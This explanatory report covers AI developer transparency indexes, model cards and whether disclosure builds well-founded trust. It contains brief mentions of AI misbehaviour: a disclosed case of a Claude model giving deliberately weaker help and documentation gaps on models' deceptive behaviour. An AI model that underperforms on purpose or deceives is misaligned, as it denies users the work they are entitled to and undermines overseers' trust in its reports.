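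|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 60% | 57% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 33% | 11% | 0% | 20% | 43% |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 71% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 32 | 17% | 44% | 75% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 33% | 22% | 75% | 20% | 29% |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

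None of the top three companies makes frontier models. IBM estimated that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million to build, including $2 million for the final pretraining run. A company with a model of that size gives away less by publishing its costs than OpenAI or Google would.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. The companies do not always explain in detail why they withhold information. Anthropic, for example, gave the same one-sentence answer for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary.

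Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power they used in the final training run. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company wanted "to really overcommunicate and be extremely transparent". Ritchie (2026) responded in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that developers could start at once by publishing the computing power used for each model, which they already know.

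### Why the average fell

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025 largely because the researchers scored a different set of companies. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, roughly a third of the overall drop. The five companies that left the index had averaged more than 60 in 2024. The four that joined it (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 in 2025.

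The indicators also changed. Only nine were unchanged, 55 were new, and the researchers made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have in the later stages of training.

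Several changes combined to lower Mistral's score from 55 to 18, the largest fall of any company. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and company-written reports score about twice as high on average. Its flagship model had also changed from open-weight to closed. The other eight companies' average score fell by only about two points, although Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and IBM rose from 64 to 95.

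Wan and colleagues acknowledge these differences but conclude that much of the industry became less transparent. Seven of the nine companies scored lower than in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

The best evidence that some companies became more secretive is that they stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power, but in 2025 it named no supplier. AI21 Labs had reported training on 1.2 trillion tokens and using about 6 × 10^23 operations, but gave neither figure for its newer model. Meta had described in a technical report which kinds of answers Llama 2 should not give. It published no technical report for Llama 4 and no similar description elsewhere. These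 examples don't measure the change in index points.

The average may rise in the next edition because the researchers matched their data indicators to the EU's template for compulsory training data summaries.

### What a point is worth

Every indicator in the index is worth one point, however useful the information is. All 13 companies earned points for publishing terms of use and a change log, which are ordinary documents for a software product. Publishing a measurement of train-test overlap would also earn one point, though it would help readers interpret every benchmark score a company reports.

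A company can earn a point without disclosing the underlying fact. If it trained its model on another company's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the company that does know. This is fair to the developer, but the public still doesn't learn the figure.

In other cases the index undervalues a useful disclosure. In 2024 Meta reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 processors. For Llama 4 it gave the type of processor and the total time, 7.38 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, but not the number of processors. Wan and colleagues list the change as a step backwards, but the hours are more useful for estimating total computation. At a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second for each processor, 7.38 million hours allow at most about 2.7 × 10^25 operations. Readers can calculate a limit from the number of processors only if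 they also know how long the processors ran.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the process. Companies' corrections and additions raised their scores by an average of 9.7 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. For each of the six companies that sent no report, the AI agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators. The researchers added what it found, but the number of omissions suggests that others remain. A gap of three points, such as the one between OpenAI and DeepSeek, is therefore weak evidence of a difference in transparency.

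Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the researchers' sample answers. This was a sensible way to fill in the form, and it may explain some of IBM's lead. Wan and colleagues also disclosed that the Stanford centre and institute behind the index have partnerships with IBM and Google, but said these did not affect the scores. IBM's lead is too large for either factor to fully explain it, since IBM published facts that no other company did, such as the sources of its licensed data.

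In 2024, requests from the index's researchers also led companies to disclose new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. But the researchers do not test whether the answers are true, and a single sentence can receive the same score as a long chapter in a system card. The index is therefore better at identifying subjects a company says nothing about than at judging the quality of what the company publishes.

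### Low scores for open-weight models

Companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points, and the others averaged 35. But high scores from IBM and AI21 Labs raised the open-weight average. The best-known open-weight developers (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged only 30.

A company earns only one point directly for publishing a model's weights. Companies that do so also tend to disclose the model's size and architecture, and all three earned three of the four points for model information. Most of the other indicators cover things that nobody can learn from the weights, such as where the data came from, who uses the model and how the company handles complaints. The three companies also lost points for leaving out details about their data, the same omission that keeps most open-weight models from being open source.

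DeepSeek got no points for monitoring after release or for information about how people use its model. Companies can't count the users of copies that run on other people's computers, which may explain part of this. But IBM, whose model is also open-weight, earned every point for monitoring, so a company that releases its weights can still explain how people can report flaws and what it does about misuse.

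According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek also scored zero on disclosing how it acquired its data, although it had named web pages, e-books and licensed datasets. To score on this indicator, a company must list every method it used. DeepSeek had also used human annotators and examples written by its own models, so a likely reason for the zero is that its list was incomplete.

Timing also lowered DeepSeek's score. The researchers did most of their searching in May and June 2025, before the revised R1 paper described the data more fully. Even if they had seen the paper, its safety tests came too long after the model's release to earn the point for risk evaluation.

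### Other ways of scoring documentation

The AI Transparency Atlas put xAI among the leading companies, with about 80%, around the time the Stanford index ranked it joint last. One reason is that the two indexes weight topics differently. In the Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues gave 45% of the total weight to safety tests and critical risks, 15% to training data, and 5% to hardware, software and energy use. The Stanford index gives 34% to how a company built its model, an area where xAI disclosed very little. The Atlas also covered newer models, including Grok 4.1, while the Stanford index scored Grok 3.

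The grading method may also matter. For the Atlas, a program searched the web for documents, and three language models voted on whether each topic had detailed coverage, a brief mention or none. Grading 50 models cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it after every release. But the high grade for xAI is hard to reconcile with the later *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026), which called Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published shorter cards since August 2025, so the Atlas's graders may have accepted fairly brief text as detailed.

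The Atlas found the largest gaps in safety documentation. Across the 50 models, documentation on deceptive behaviour lost 148 of the 200 available points, and documentation on hallucinations, or invented facts, lost 124. In a separate sample of 100 model cards on Hugging Face, more than 90% described the model's architecture, while about 65% covered safety evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic show the reverse pattern. In the Stanford index, both earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% of those for safeguards built into the model, but OpenAI got none for basic information about the model and Anthropic got a quarter. Rules for small developers would therefore have to fill different gaps from rules for frontier companies.

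The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) uses an independent review panel to assess companies on safety. A company could publish a great deal about poor safety practices, so a high transparency score doesn't guarantee a high safety score.

Longer documentation does not always make models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Differences in tests and settings also made the results hard to compare. They then tried to fit the most useful findings for each model onto something the size of a trading card. The resulting website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, covers 28 models from nine developers.

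### Whether disclosure changes trust

Few members of the public will spend hours reading system cards. If the documents affect public trust, they probably do so mainly through journalists, independent reviewers and business customers who read them and share their judgements.

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how much a system card or a score in the Stanford index changes people's trust in the company behind a model. Even in healthcare, *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to explore patients' views of AI documentation.

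General surveys of trust in AI companies could not answer the question, because most respondents will not have read any documentation and their views may change for other reasons. Reported AI incidents reached a record 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). If trust fell that year, the incidents might explain it better than the decline in transparency scores. A better test would show randomly chosen people different amounts of documentation for the same model, then measure both what they say about the company and whether they rely on the model when they should.

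The closest evidence on how disclosure affects trust comes from an experiment on news articles. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* compared detailed statements about how a newsroom had used AI with one-line statements. Only the detailed statements lowered trust ratings and subscriptions. Both kinds led readers to check sources more often, and the detailed ones did so more. Yet about two-thirds of participants said they preferred detailed statements.

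These results concern AI in journalism, and customers reading about a model's test results may react differently from readers who learn that AI helped write an article. But the results show that people can want information that makes them less trusting. They also show why a fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure of disclosure, since a reader who checks an article's sources has a better basis for believing it than one who accepts it at once.

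In the Stanford index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building a product on a model takes on the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about data and safeguards. IBM advertises Granite with the line "Enterprise AI demands enterprise-grade trust". Some sellers therefore seem to expect disclosure to win customers, but this is not evidence that it does, and with so few companies the difference in scores could have other causes.

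### Trust and well-founded trust

A favourable report is good evidence only if a worse model would have received a worse report. Suppose 70% of the models on the market are safe enough for a certain task. If 90% of the safe models and 30% of the unsafe ones come with favourable reports, a buyer who sees such a report should be 87.5% confident that the model is safe. If developers choose which results to publish so carefully that 80% of the unsafe models also get favourable reports, the buyer should be only 72% confident, and one who remains 87.5% confident trusts the developer too much.

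An unfavourable report in the first market should lower the buyer's confidence from 70% to 25%. That loss of trust would be justified, and it could prevent harm.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which people made choices in a simulated market for AI products. The researchers varied how common poor systems were and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of an ideal buyer who drew the correct conclusions from the same information. This comparison is a better measure than asking people how much they trust a product, because disclosure can improve their decisions without making them more trusting.

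The difference matters for frontier developers because being candid can draw criticism. Anthropic could have avoided the criticism of Claude Fable 5's deliberately weaker help, at least for a time, by not disclosing it. Meta's misleading Arena score made Llama 4 look better until Arena tested the public version. If customers judge companies only by the impressions they make, developers have a reason to publish fewer unwelcome results.

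Candour can also help a company in the long run. If a developer regularly reports bad results, readers have some reason to believe its good ones. But a company could admit small faults so that readers are less likely to suspect it of hiding large ones, and readers can't tell from the document alone whether it is doing this.
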